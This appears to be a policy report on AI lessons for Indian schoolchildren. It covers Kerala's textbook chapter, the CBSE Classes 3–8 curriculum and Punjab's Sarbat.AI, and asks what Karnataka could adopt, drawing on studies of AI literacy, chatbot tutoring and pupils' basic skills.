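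The exercise teaches much less about how AI learns. Sadath said that pupils would create their own AI program, but the part that recognises expressions comes with PictoBlox. Its developers used faces that a computer had already analysed, and the pupils don't seem to collect or label data, or train a model. In a set of slides called *Computer Vision*, the schoolteacher Akhil explains AI to Indian pupils in two steps: a system learns from data, then makes predictions about new data. The Kerala exercise covers only the prediction step.

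A class could add the first step with a tool such as Teachable Machine. Six children might each pose ten times smiling and ten times frowning, which gives 120 photographs. The others sort these into "smiling" and "frowning", and the software looks for patterns that separate the two. The class then tests it on six children who were not in the photographs. If it keeps getting children with glasses wrong, the pupils can check whether any of the first six wore glasses, add photographs of children who do, and train it again.

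Pupils could look for mistakes in the ready-made version too, although the study notes don't include this. Scratch Foundation's *Face Sensing*, which describes similar blocks in Scratch, says they work best on brightly lit faces close to the camera. Pupils could test their program ten times beside a window and ten times at the back of the room, then compare the results. This would take a few minutes and need no extra equipment.

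A teacher should also discuss the program's limits. A child who smiles while feeling miserable will get a happy smiley, because the program analyses only her face. Sadath described it as software that identifies emotions, which could lead pupils to trust such systems too much. The European Union has banned most use of AI to infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, partly because the science behind it is doubtful. A game with smileys is very different from a school monitoring its pupils, but twelve-year-olds can understand why such monitoring might be unfair.

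Karnataka would also need to check whether PictoBlox sends camera pictures off the computer before asking hundreds of thousands of children to use it. The Scratch Foundation promises that its own blocks process faces on the computer and send nothing away, and PictoBlox may do the same.

### Laptops and money

KITE puts the software on laptops that schools already have. It had equipped 45,000 classrooms for Classes 8 to 12 before turning to younger pupils in 2019. Madhyamam's *Primary schools in Kerala set to get hi-tech classrooms by July* reported that KITE was ordering 23,170 projectors and 55,086 laptops with speakers for 9,941 primary schools, which in Kerala include Class 7. The order averaged between five and six laptops a school. About two-thirds of the laptops had arrived by the end of August 2019, according to OpenGov Asia. In 2023 V Sivankutty, then education minister, announced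 that KITE would supply another 36,366 laptops to state-run schools, according to Lokmat Times' *Kerala govt schools to get 36,366 more laptops*.

There is no public figure for the cost of the AI chapter. It was probably small, since the state was already revising the textbook and had bought the laptops. Equipment was the main expense. In 2019, Kerala set aside Rs 252 crore to equip its primary schools, or about Rs 2.5 lakh per school. At the same rate, Karnataka would spend about Rs 600 crore on its higher primary schools. Six KEO computers for each school would cost about Rs 370 crore with accessories but without projectors.

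Madhyamam reported in *Teachers accused of spiriting away students’ laptops* that some schools received laptops but kept them from pupils, saying they had nowhere secure to put them. The newspaper blamed weak checks by KITE and the education department. KITE may have tightened its checks since. Karnataka could face the same problem, because head teachers who are responsible for expensive laptops may feel safest keeping them locked away.

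### Who received the training

The 80,000 teachers Kerala set out to train in AI in 2024 taught Classes 8 to 12, according to Careers360's *Kerala to train 80,000 teachers in using AI for instruction* (2024), so they were not the teachers of the Class 7 chapter. Their three-day course covered deepfakes, responsible use, and how to summarise text, make images and presentations, and write prompts, as Careers360's *Kerala minister praises AI training for teachers* reported. It mostly taught them to use AI tools, much like the training Google offers teachers in Maharashtra.

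A separate order covered Class 7 teachers. Sivankutty, who was still education minister, instructed officials to train all primary teachers on the new ICT textbooks from June 2024, when pupils began using them. No figures seem to be public for how many teachers took part or how long the training lasted, so it is unclear how well prepared they were to explain computer vision.

The course for secondary teachers does show how fast a state can train teachers when it has a good team of trainers. KITE first gave 180 of its own trainers a month of instruction in AI, according to Channel I Am. They then taught teachers in groups of 25. The course began on 2 May, and 20,120 teachers had finished it by the end of the month. Karnataka would need to train about 23,700 teachers to have one in every higher primary school. At Kerala's pace, a three-day course for them would take about five weeks, but Karnataka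 would first have to find and prepare the trainers.

### Growth since 2024

Kerala extended AI topics to Classes 8, 9 and 10 in 2025, and Sadath said more than 80,000 teachers had completed the training by then (Parvana, 2025, *A for AI, B for Bot, C for ChatGPT*). That year the state also planned to introduce 4.3 lakh Class 10 pupils to robotics. In one task, they make a robot that detects raindrops and moves to shelter. KITE prepared the Class 10 book, *Information & Communications Technology* (SCERT Kerala, 2025), for the state's curriculum council.

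AI is still one part of a broad computing course. The 2025 books also gave more space to other digital skills. Onmanorama (2025) reported that they included animation, visual effects, gaming and comics, and that a Class 3 chapter teaches musical notes.

The programme has so far continued under a new government. The United Democratic Front, an alliance led by the Congress party, was in office by the summer of 2026, with N Samsudheen as education minister and Sadath still running KITE. In July the new government launched Digital Square, a package of free educational software for primary schools. Careers360's *Kerala govt launches programme to boost digital learning in primary schools* (2026) reported that the government also planned to bring Little KITEs, the state's technology clubs for pupils, to upper primary schools. A new protocol requires every school to set up a cyber safety committee,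 partly to protect pupils from AI-related risks.

Samsudheen has also promised to revise the school curriculum to include new technologies such as AI, as Siraj Daily (2026) reported in Malayalam. It is unclear what this will add to the existing chapters.

Digital Square is only for schools with the necessary hardware. In September the government expected it to reach around 6,000 schools, according to ThePrint's *Digital Square project to provide digital learning facilities in 6,000 Keralam schools*. That is about three-fifths of the number due to receive laptops in 2019. The government may be starting with some schools and adding others later, but many of the original laptops are now seven years old and some have presumably stopped working. Karnataka would need to budget for replacements from the start.

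### What pupils have learned

A third cohort of pupils is now using the Class 7 book, but no evaluation, inspection or survey of what pupils learned from its AI chapter appears to be public. The published figures count pupils, teachers and laptops. They show that a state can put AI into the textbook of every twelve-year-old in its schools, which is an achievement, but not that the children understood the chapter or even that every school taught it.

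Judging by the study notes, pupils could do well without understanding much. The notes have one assessment question, which asks for situations in which people use computer vision and gives unlocking a phone with a face as an example. A child could easily memorise the suggested answers, which include self-driving cars and agricultural monitoring. A better question would describe a program that fails on faces in dim light and ask why.

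Kerala already holds practical examinations in IT, and could find out more at little cost by giving a few hundred Class 7 pupils a short test before and after the chapter. Karnataka could do the same in a pilot, and would then know more about its own lessons than Kerala seems to know about its lessons after two and a half years.

### How Karnataka compares

Kerala already had a computing subject, equipment, teachers it could train and a public technology body when it added AI lessons, and Karnataka is weaker in all four areas.

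| Condition | Kerala | Karnataka |
|---|---|---|
| Computing subject before Class 7 | Yes, with state textbooks from Class 1 | Apparently not in most government schools |
| Equipment | Laptops for 9,941 primary schools from 2019 | Computer labs in 23 per cent of government schools with Class 6 or above |
| Trained permanent teachers | Large training programmes for teachers already in post | About a quarter of primary posts vacant |
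| Public technology body | KITE, within the education department | KEONICS, which built a computer but does not run lessons |

The evidence is clearest on equipment, because the education ministry's figures cover every government school in Karnataka with a Class 6. The evidence on whether schools teach computing as a subject is indirect. Madhu Bangarappa was still promising computer education from the primary stage in December 2026, which suggests that most schools don't have it, although a few, such as the one in Hinkal, teach coding. Without a computing subject, Karnataka could add a short AI chapter to an existing textbook. The mathematics textbook would be a sensible choice, since Class 6 pupils already make tables and bar charts in that subject.

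Karnataka lacks enough permanent teachers and relies on guest teachers to fill the gaps. It is hard to say how much better off Kerala is, because the reports on its training don't separate permanent teachers from temporary ones. But small schools are much less of a problem in Kerala. A teacher who is alone with several classes can hardly leave for three days of training, and Kerala has only 63 single-teacher schools, compared with 7,349 in Karnataka, according to the Ministry of Education's *Various Technological Infrastructure and Facilities in Schools* (2026).

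KEONICS, a public technology body in Karnataka, can supply machines and is preparing some training material, but it works with the IT department and has no role in writing textbooks. In Kerala, KITE prepares the book, chooses the software, installs it and trains the teachers, so the lessons are likely to match the software on the laptops. Karnataka would have to divide this work between two departments and probably a company.

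Building an equivalent of KITE would take years, but Karnataka could ask KITE for help. KITE already works outside Kerala, in the Lakshadweep islands, whose schools follow the Kerala curriculum. Metro Vaartha's *KITE launches online AI Training* reported that KITE was offering the islands' teachers an online AI course and would supply robotics kits to their schools. Karnataka has its own curriculum, so the arrangement could not be the same, but it would be a modest request to ask for permission to adapt the Kannada textbook and a few weeks with KITE's trainers.

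## The national curriculum for Classes 3 to 8, and Punjab's version

Karnataka could also draw on a national course that includes Class 6. On 1 April 2026 the Union education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, launched the CBSE's curriculum on computational thinking and AI for Classes 3 to 8. Computational thinking means breaking a problem into steps, finding patterns and writing procedures, with or without a computer.

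The board first introduced AI in 2019, as an optional Class 9 subject, and by 2025 its schools could also offer a 15-hour module from Class 6. In October 2025 the education ministry decided to start AI lessons in Class 3 from the next school year, which left about five months to write the material. The expert committee included Karthik Raman, a professor of data science at IIT Madras, and two specialists from Azim Premji University in Bengaluru, so Karnataka's officials could seek advice locally.

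### What the curriculum contains

CBSE's *Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence Classes 3-8 Curriculum* is meant to produce "AI-ready" children who can reason through a problem, understand where AI affects daily life and use technology responsibly. But most of the teaching time goes to computational thinking. Classes 3 to 5 have no AI lessons. They get 50 hours a year of puzzles and activities, which teachers fit into mathematics and a subject called The World Around Us.

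If Madhu Bangarappa had the CBSE's model in mind when he proposed starting in Class 3, Karnataka's eight-year-olds would be studying number patterns and folding paper, and the critics who worried about chatbots would have little to object to.

AI begins in Class 6, when the total rises to 100 hours a year.

| Part of the Class 6 course | Hours | What pupils do | Who teaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
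| Computational thinking | 40 | Puzzles linked to each chapter of the mathematics textbook | Mathematics and other subject teachers |
| Introduction to AI | 20 | Four topics of five hours each | Computer teacher |
| Projects | 40 | Two projects, such as comparing the weather in different states | Subject and computer teachers together |

The 20 hours of AI come to about 34 minutes a week over a 35-week year, a little less than in Telangana's programme. The board describes all these hours as flexible.

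| AI topic in Class 6 | Examples from the pupils' handbook |
|---|---|
| What AI is | Deciding whether a washing machine with a timer uses AI; learning the names of three kinds of machine learning |
| Data | Putting a family's favourite meals in a table; drawing a bar chart of sales from a lemonade stall |
| Patterns and decisions | Noticing that practice improves a basketball player's score, then deciding what to do about it |
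| Ethics and online safety | Finding the mistakes of Arjun, a Class 6 boy who copies an essay and clicks on a link promising a free game |

In Class 7 pupils move on to computer vision, language processing and bias. In Class 8 they study the stages of an AI project and try tools that need no programming, such as image classifiers and chatbots.

Teachers are supposed to use puzzles, discussion and group work. They assess pupils through projects, journals, observation, written tests and practical examinations. CBSE's *Computational Thinking & Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the slides for an April webinar, describes the course as "largely unplugged", meaning much of it needs no computer. That would suit Karnataka, where most government schools have no computer lab.

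### One Class 6 exercise, worked through

An activity in CBSE's *Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence Class 6 Teacher Handbook* (2026) takes 35 minutes and needs only paper, a pencil and a ruler. Pupils draw a circle with twelve evenly spaced points, numbered like a clock. They choose a starting point, add the same number repeatedly, and join the points with straight lines until they return to the start.

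Starting at 3 and adding 3 each time, they go 3 → 6 → 9 → 12 → 3, which makes a square in four steps. When they add 5, they have to continue round the circle past 12, so 10 + 5 takes them to 3. The full route is 5 → 10 → 3 → 8 → 1 → 6 → 11 → 4 → 9 → 2 → 7 → 12 → 5, which visits every point and makes a twelve-pointed star.

| Number added | Steps back to the start | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 11 | 12 | Twelve-sided polygon |
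| 2 or 10 | 6 | Hexagon |
| 3 or 9 | 4 | Square |
| 4 or 8 | 3 | Triangle |
| 5 or 7 | 12 | Twelve-pointed star |
| 6 | 2 | Straight line |

Pupils then look for the reason. They get back to the start when the total they have added is a multiple of 12. If they add 5 each time, the first such total is 60, which takes 12 steps. If they add 8, it is 24, which takes three steps. In general, the number of steps is the lowest common multiple of 12 and the number added, divided by the number added. The numbers in each pair, such as 2 and 10, make the same shape because adding 10 on this circle is the same as going back 2.

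The handbook first explains the polygons by saying that 2, 3 and 4 are factors of 12 and 5 is not. This explanation is incomplete, since 8 and 9 aren't factors of 12 either and they make a triangle and a square. The common-multiple rule covers every case, including a circle with 20 points, which the handbook leaves for teachers to explore. Adding 8 there takes 40 ÷ 8 = 5 steps and makes a five-pointed star that touches only five of the points.

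This is a good mathematics lesson in which the children practise following a procedure exactly and explaining a pattern, but it contains no AI. The board believes such reasoning prepares them to understand AI later.

### How well the AI lessons explain AI

The AI lessons are weaker than the puzzles. Pupils learn the names of three methods: supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that come with the right answers; unsupervised learning, in which it groups examples without answers; and reinforcement learning, in which it improves through trial, error and reward. In one exercise, pupils match four tasks to these methods. Filtering spam from email and predicting house prices from past sales are supervised, grouping customers by shopping habits is unsupervised, and a game program that improves by winning and losing uses reinforcement learning.

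The board argues that this is not too hard for Class 6 because children already know the ideas from everyday life and only need the names. But some of its everyday examples are wrong. To explain labelled data, the pupils' handbook describes a teacher collecting notebooks with names on them. To illustrate unlabelled data, it describes the teacher working out who owns notebooks without names from the handwriting. But she can only do that because she has already seen each child's handwriting with a name attached, so she is relying on labelled examples. A stranger sorting the notebooks into piles of similar handwriting, without knowing whose they were, would be closer to unsupervised learning.

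The handbook's comparison of AI with ordinary automation could also mislead. According to CBSE, an automatic machine gives the same output for the same input, while an AI system's output may differ because it "learns continuously". But many AI systems stop learning once they are in use. The rule for scam messages in the Class 9 lesson came from examples, yet it always gives the same answer to the same message.

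The Class 6 topics do not include generative AI, even though one of the board's reasons for the curriculum is that pupils increasingly use such tools for homework. A Class 6 child could finish the year knowing who proposed the Turing Test without learning that a chatbot can invent facts. The exercise with dice and sentences about cows would teach this in a single lesson.

The end-of-chapter exercises also fall short of the board's promise to move away from memorising. The board stresses in its slides that no question asks a child to memorise a definition, but pupils have to fill in the missing word in "Data means raw ___ and figures". Another exercise, on identifying types of data, has the heading "Classify the following as AI or Automation", which is probably left over from the previous chapter. These mistakes are easy to correct, but they suggest the writers were in a hurry.

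### From launch to classroom

Schools had very little time to prepare. The board sent them the curriculum on 1 April, the day of the launch and the first day of its school year. It announced the handbooks on 9 April and held the webinar on 28 April, when it still listed the project ideas and marking guides as "coming soon", although projects take up 40 of the 100 hours in Class 6.

Teacher training came later still. On 12 May the national school education secretary, Sanjay Kumar, said that teachers would train during the summer break and start teaching the new material when schools reopened, according to News On AIR's *NCERT & CBSE jointly introduced computational thinking and AI curriculum* (2026). The board's planned workshops last one day and count as six hours of training. The board had suggested 20 days of induction for teachers of the older Class 9 subject. Class 6 needs less, but six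 hours is little for a teacher who has never studied computing and has to explain three kinds of machine learning.

Support continued in August, when the board and IIT Gandhinagar launched an eight-part online series that explains AI with everyday objects such as matchboxes, as India Education Diary's *CBSE and IIT Gandhinagar Launch New Season of 3030 Eklavya* (2026) reported. It is unclear how many schools were teaching the course by late 2026, or how many of the planned hours they taught.

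Critics questioned the plan within days of the launch. Vision IAS's *CBSE’s AI curriculum* (2026), a current-affairs summary on an exam-coaching site, called the goals lofty and the details unclear, and questioned whether the course would work in practice. The ministry mostly cites its materials in defending the plan. At the launch, Pradhan said that structured modules, "comprehensive teacher handbooks" and assessment frameworks supported the curriculum, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Union Education Minister launches CBSE’s new curriculum on Computational Thinking* (2026).

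That answer is fair for the mathematics puzzles, because the teachers' handbook gives a worked solution to each one and a mathematics teacher could use it with little training. It is much less convincing for the AI lessons, where a teacher who relies on the notebook example will pass the mistake on to the class.

### Whether Karnataka could use it

Karnataka's state-board schools don't have to follow the curriculum. CBSE addressed its launch circular to its own affiliated schools and sent copies to education authorities in several states and territories, including Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand, but not to Karnataka's. The circular of 9 April, *Students’ and Teachers’ Resource books for course on Computational Thinking* (2026), described the course as part of a "unified national curriculum", but a CBSE revision a few days later left those words out.

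The state's education department could still adopt it. The handbooks are free to download, although the department should get the board's permission before translating or changing them. An English-medium school with a computer teacher could start almost immediately, but adopting the course unchanged would be impractical for most government schools.

The biggest obstacle is that the curriculum relies on a computer teacher to teach the AI topics and assess the projects, and most higher primary schools probably don't have one. If specialists taught all 60 hours of AI and projects in about 23,700 schools, Karnataka would need roughly 1,700 of them for Class 6 alone, more than three times the number of computer science teachers it is recruiting. But little in the Class 6 topics requires a specialist. A mathematics or science teacher could teach data, patterns and online safety, and could manage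 the introduction to AI with a better handbook.

The puzzles also follow the chapters of NCERT's Class 6 mathematics textbook in order, from number patterns to negative numbers. If Karnataka's schools use a different book, somebody will have to match each puzzle to the right chapter.

Most of the puzzles would be fairly easy to translate into Kannada because they consist of shapes, grids and numbers, but some would need replacing. In one, the code for 3 is "free", for 5 "dive" and for 10 "hen", and pupils must notice that each word rhymes with its number. They then find the prime factor of 169, which is 13, and choose "routine" because it rhymes with "thirteen". In Kannada, three is *mooru* and thirteen is *hadimooru*. A word that rhymes with one will usually rhyme with the other, so a Kannada version would need different numbers as well as different words. In another puzzle, pupils find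 English number names hidden in a row of letters, and in a third they identify which capital letters are symmetrical.

The AI chapters would take more care to translate because the translators would have to choose words for "labelled data" and "supervised learning". The Kannada edition of Kerala's textbook may help with some of the vocabulary. It would make sense to correct the examples at the same time and add a page for teachers on the questions children are likely to ask. The department could then try the result in a few dozen ordinary schools before printing it for the rest.

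Karnataka could start with the 20 hours of AI and one 20-hour project, which would be more realistic than taking all 100 hours. The project on weather could use temperatures from a newspaper. Pupils would have missed the three years of puzzles that the CBSE intends as preparation, but so have the children now taking the course in the CBSE's own schools.

### What happens after Class 8

The new curriculum has also changed what the CBSE offers older pupils, which affects Karnataka's existing course. In its April circular, the board announced that it was ending its other AI courses for Class 9 from 2026–27, while pupils already in Class 10 would finish theirs. That seems to include subject 417, on which Karnataka probably based its own Class 9 course, although the board still lists it as an optional subject for the year. Karnataka may therefore have adopted a syllabus just as the CBSE was dropping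 it. The course can still be useful, but the state can't count on the CBSE to update it.

This year, schools were supposed to use a set of NCERT modules instead and do the marking themselves. According to Hindustan Times, NCERT did not release its 20-hour module on machine learning, deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio) and data privacy until 23 October. By then, the CBSE's school year was almost seven months old.

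The module assumes no knowledge of AI, so it suits pupils who missed the lessons in Classes 6 to 8. It will suit later pupils less well, because those now in Class 8 should reach Class 9 in April 2027 after 20 hours of AI lessons, and those now in Class 6 should reach it two years later after 60. NCERT is also writing AI textbooks for these classes, which could take this into account.

On 31 October, a week after the module came out, the Hindi newspaper Patrika reported that the CBSE had removed AI and computational thinking from the Class 9 syllabus. The report probably refers to the board's plan for a compulsory subject, in which case schools could still use the NCERT module. Either way, Karnataka would be unwise to design its Class 6 lessons as preparation for what the CBSE teaches in Class 9.

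### Punjab's Sarbat.AI

Punjab's plan goes further than the CBSE's. In July 2026 its education minister, Harjot Singh Bains, launched Sarbat.AI (*sarbat* means "everyone" in Punjabi), which is to make AI a mainstream subject from Class 1 to Class 12. Shukla (2026) reports in *Punjab introduces Artificial Intelligence as main subject for Classes 1 to 12* that Bains called Punjab the first Indian state to do this.

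In the first phase of Punjab's plan, schools add AI to the computer science course in Classes 8 to 12, so it is not yet a separate subject. Pupils learn through online classes, recorded lectures and projects. The second phase will extend the lessons to Classes 1 to 7, but the launch announcement gave no date for it. Eleven-year-olds in Punjab, like those in Karnataka, may therefore have to wait for AI lessons.

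The programme covers nearly 31.5 lakh pupils in about 25,172 schools, both government schools and private schools affiliated to the state board. The company Neeev AI is providing the technology. Google, Intel, the design company Canva and an organisation called FA-AI are to help with AI literacy and teacher training. FA-AI had already worked with the state board on a pilot that ended in a statewide hackathon, a competition to build software in a short time.

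Punjab's main advantage over Karnataka is its 12,424 computer science teachers, who are to lead the second phase. They number about one for every two schools in the programme. At that ratio, Karnataka's higher primary schools would have nearly 12,000. Punjab also plans to train more than two lakh teachers of all subjects, but mainly to use AI in their teaching and assessment, which won't necessarily prepare them to teach children how AI works.

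Recorded lectures could spare each school from finding its own AI expert, and Karnataka could make similar recordings in Kannada. But many of its government schools have no internet and would need the lectures on a memory stick. A recording also can't help a child who has misunderstood the start of the lesson. Punjab's figures for schools and pupils are targets from the launch, and they don't show how many children have had a lesson or what they learned.

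In July, Tamil Nadu's chief minister, Vijay, discussed with officials AI lessons for Classes 6 to 12 in government schools, according to the Tamil-language newspaper Daily Thanthi (2026). This was only a proposal, but nearly all of the state's government schools for this age group have computer labs, so Tamil Nadu could carry it out much more easily than Karnataka.

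## What studies show about teaching AI at this age, and whether basic skills should come first

Kerala, Telangana and the CBSE don't appear to have published results on learning, so the evidence on AI lessons comes mostly from small studies in richer countries, usually with pupils a little older than those in Class 6.

### Short courses about AI

In three government high schools in New South Wales, Australia, pupils spent a day in workshops on how AI learns from data and on its ethics. Depending on the school, they then had lessons on either safety and misinformation or careers. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of 205 pupils beforehand and 163 afterwards, with no comparison group. The pupils were aged 12 to 17, and two-thirds were in the youngest two year groups.

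Pupils rated their own knowledge of AI higher after the workshops, with an effect size of 0.45 (researchers usually call 0.3 medium and 0.5 large). Their confidence in using AI tools rose less, with an effect size of 0.28. They also had to identify which everyday products use AI.

| Product | Said it uses AI, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 38.5% | 65.6% |
| Spotify | 60.5% | 76.7% |
| Face unlock on a phone | 60.0% | 71.2% |
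| Calculator | 28.8% | 30.1% |
| Microwave | 10.2% | 11.0% |

These answers are better evidence than the self-ratings. If pupils had only learned to answer "AI" more often, the figures for calculators and microwaves would have risen too. But three in ten still thought a calculator uses AI. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match each pupil's two sets of answers, and the second survey had 42 fewer pupils. If the least interested dropped out, the improvement looks larger than it was.

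Interest in AI careers rose slightly, by 0.19. This only weakly supports Karnataka's hope of a larger skilled workforce, because the pupils answered on the day of the workshops and nobody checked what they later chose to study.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), a French study, measured what pupils did with a chatbot as well as what they thought about it. Seventy-six pupils aged 13 to 15 took a two-hour workshop on how chatbots produce text, why they make mistakes and how to check their answers. Two days later, they and 40 others from the same school each worked on six science problems with a chatbot's help.

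Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out something important. For a problem about why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room, for example, a poor prompt might be "Why do spoons feel cold?" The pupils did not know that some prompts were worse than others.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
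| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average mark out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference on good prompts could easily be due to chance. The workshop's clearest effect was on follow-up questions, which trained pupils asked twice as often. The gain in marks was modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations, which means an average pupil from the workshop would have scored higher than about 62 per cent of untrained pupils.

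Even that gain is uncertain. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, so the workshop classes may already have been better at science. About a quarter of the pupils who attended the workshop, 27 in all, missed the test. Pupils could also use the chatbot throughout, so the marks measure how well they used it rather than how much science they learned.

The French results also give reason to doubt the Australian ones. Before the test, pupils answered questions about their views of AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits, and their answers had almost no correlation with their marks (0.01). Karnataka should therefore judge a pilot by testing children rather than asking how much they feel they have learned. For example, it could give them a wrong answer from a chatbot and see whether they question it.

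Some short lessons fail. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly chose some high-school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. Both groups then solved puzzles with its suggestions, half of which were wrong. Students who had read the text followed wrong suggestions about as often as the others, and they ignored more of the correct ones. Pupils in the French workshop practised on real answers in small groups, which may explain why their results were better. If Karnataka simply adds a chapter to a textbook, it could get the same poor results as Puppart and Aru.

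Few studies include eleven-year-olds. *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education* (2025), a review of the field, shows that research on teaching AI has grown much faster in colleges than in schools. *Developing Middle School Students' AI Literacy* (Lee and colleagues, 2021), one of the school studies it lists, describes a 30-hour online summer workshop for American children aged 10 to 14. The children seemed to gain a general understanding of AI, but the study had no comparison group, and children who spend part of their summer learning about AI are probably keener than most.

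Lessons without computers are more relevant to Karnataka. Bergh and colleagues cite earlier research in which such lessons improved children's understanding, particularly among younger pupils and in poorly equipped schools. When they asked their own pupils how to improve the workshops, 45 per cent suggested more hands-on activities.

None of these studies measured whether pupils still understood AI a few years later, or whether the lessons helped anyone find a job. A child who learns about training data at eleven may have forgotten it by the Class 9 course.

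### Using a chatbot for schoolwork

The best-known experiment on chatbots and schoolwork involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics in one of three ways. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, in a form much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of answers and drew on solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers. After each practice session, all the pupils took an exam without any help.

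| Compared with textbooks and notes | Marks in practice, with the tool | Marks in the examination, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the solution, so they practised less than they seemed to. They didn't realise that they had learned less. The tutor prevented most of the harm, but its users did no better in the examination than pupils with a textbook, despite getting far higher marks in practice. Practice marks alone would have made both tools look far more successful than they were.

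These pupils were at least three years older than a Class 6 child. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4, but that may not help much with this problem, because a child can copy a correct answer without understanding it.

Newer evidence is more favourable on average. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a review of generative AI in mathematics that is updated as new studies appear, pools 12 randomised trials and finds an average gain of 0.35 standard deviations, though the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.67. Studies without random assignment showed a larger gain, 0.54, perhaps because keener classes or teachers were more likely to use the AI. Estimates were also higher in primary education and where pupils used the tools for longer, though longer studies may have differed in other ways.

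This doesn't contradict the Turkish result, since an average can include both helpful and harmful tools. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) describes earlier reviews' conclusions as inconsistent. Many of the underlying studies are also weak. *Artificial Intelligence in Elementary STEM Education* (2025) reports that 38 per cent of studies in science and mathematics teaching for younger children had fewer than 50 participants and 45 per cent lasted under four weeks.

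None of the studies in *LLAMA LIMA* recorded how much pupils already knew about AI, so they can't show whether AI lessons help children learn more from a chatbot. That would be one of the best reasons to offer the lessons. Until someone tests this, it would be safer for Karnataka's Class 6 pupils to use chatbots on a teacher's shared screen, or to use software that gives hints, than to ask for answers on their own.

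### How well the children read and calculate

The strongest objection to AI lessons in Class 6 is that many of the children still can't read a simple text or do a division sum. A child who reads slowly will struggle with a worksheet about training data and might gain more from spending the time on reading.

In the Annual Status of Education Report (ASER), a household survey, surveyors ask each rural child to read a short Class 2 text and divide a three-digit number by a single digit. The Karnataka figures below come from ASER Centre's *Annual Status of Education Report 2024* and The News Minute's *7.1% of Karnataka’s class 3 students can’t read letters*.

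| Class in 2024 | Type of school | Can read a Class 2 text | Can divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Government | 15.4% | – |
| 5 | Government | 32% | 19% |
| 6–8 | All | 51.6% | 33.2% |
| 8 | Government | – | 35% |

Perhaps two in five government school children in Class 6 can read the text and about a quarter can divide. These are estimates based on the classes on either side, because these sources give no separate figure for Class 6. Private schools do only moderately better, with 37.8 per cent of their Class 5 pupils able to read the text and 25 per cent able to divide.

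The share of children in Classes 6 to 8 who could read the text fell from 62 per cent in 2018 to 48.8 per cent in 2022, after the pandemic closed schools, and had recovered only slightly by 2024. The share who could do division has returned almost to its 2018 level. In the Kalaburagi region in the north-east, 43.6 per cent of children in these classes could read the text, compared with 66.2 per cent in the Mysuru region.

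Children who were in Class 3 in 2024 will reach Class 6 in June 2027, the earliest the AI lessons could realistically start. Only 15.4 per cent of those in government schools could read a Class 2 text in 2024, but that was twice the 7.7 per cent of Class 3 children who could in 2022. The first children to have AI lessons may therefore read better than today's Class 6 pupils, though many will still be behind.

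A larger test, taken by 181,642 Class 6 children in August and September 2024, covered the mathematics they should have learned in Class 5. The Akshara Foundation, a Bengaluru charity that works with the state on mathematics in government primary schools, helps villages run contests in the subject. Its *Gram Panchayat Level Maths Contests Report 2024–25* (2025) gives the share of the Class 6 children who could manage each skill.

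| Skill | Class 6 children who managed it |
|---|---|
| Addition | 64% |
| Data handling | 54% |
| Subtraction | 44% |
| Division | 36% |
| Multiplication | 34% |

The contests did not use a random sample, and six of the state's 34 education districts took no part. Children who stayed away may have been weaker at mathematics. The test also differed from ASER's, so the higher figure for division doesn't show that ASER was wrong, and both sets of results indicate the same problem.

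PARAKH, the national assessment body, tested Class 6 pupils in December 2024. Across India, state government schools averaged 52 per cent in language and 43 per cent in mathematics, according to Careers360's *Parakh Rashtriya Sarvekshan*. In the education ministry's index of state performance, Karnataka scored 59.4 out of 240 for learning in both 2022–23 and 2023–24, Deccan Herald reported. No new national test was held between those years, so the identical scores probably reflect the same earlier test results rather than two years without progress.

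The contest results can help teachers decide what to expect of children in an AI lesson. More of the children can handle data than can multiply. The exercise on scam messages needs no multiplication or division, but explaining the CBSE's puzzle with twelve points on a circle is harder because the explanation depends on common multiples. About two-thirds of these children could probably draw the puzzle's star but not explain it.

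A strict rule of teaching basic skills first would also delay science and history, which schools teach even to children who read poorly. Few people would cancel those subjects until everyone catches up. But they already have textbooks and a place in the timetable, while AI would be an addition, so it is reasonable to expect the government to show that AI lessons are worth the time they take.

### AI that teaches the basics

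The government can reply that it also uses AI to teach reading and arithmetic. Its main programme for this is Kalika Deepa, which the education department runs with the non-profit EkStep Foundation. Pupils use AI software to practise Kannada, English and mathematics. Deccan Herald reported that the department tried it in three schools in Koppal and Tumakuru districts in 2024–25 and then decided to extend it to 1,145 schools with 144,062 pupils.

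The evidence for that expansion was very weak. The department's circular mentioned "a noticeable improvement" in reading and mathematics but apparently gave no marks and no comparison with other schools, and children usually improve over a year anyway. The choice of districts was sensible, because Koppal was among the weaker districts in the Class 6 mathematics contests and Tumakuru among the best. But three schools are too few to show whether the software works equally well in both.

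Kalika Deepa is cheap because EkStep charges nothing and the department set aside only Rs 1.38 crore, or about Rs 96 a pupil, for internet access, headphones and training. At the same cost per school, running it in all of the roughly 6,600 government schools that have both a Class 6 and a computer lab would cost about Rs 8 crore. Schools without computers can't join, and they may include many of those that need the most help.

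Schools must report their progress every three months, so the department should now have a lot of information. It could publish the results and compare them with those of similar schools outside the programme.

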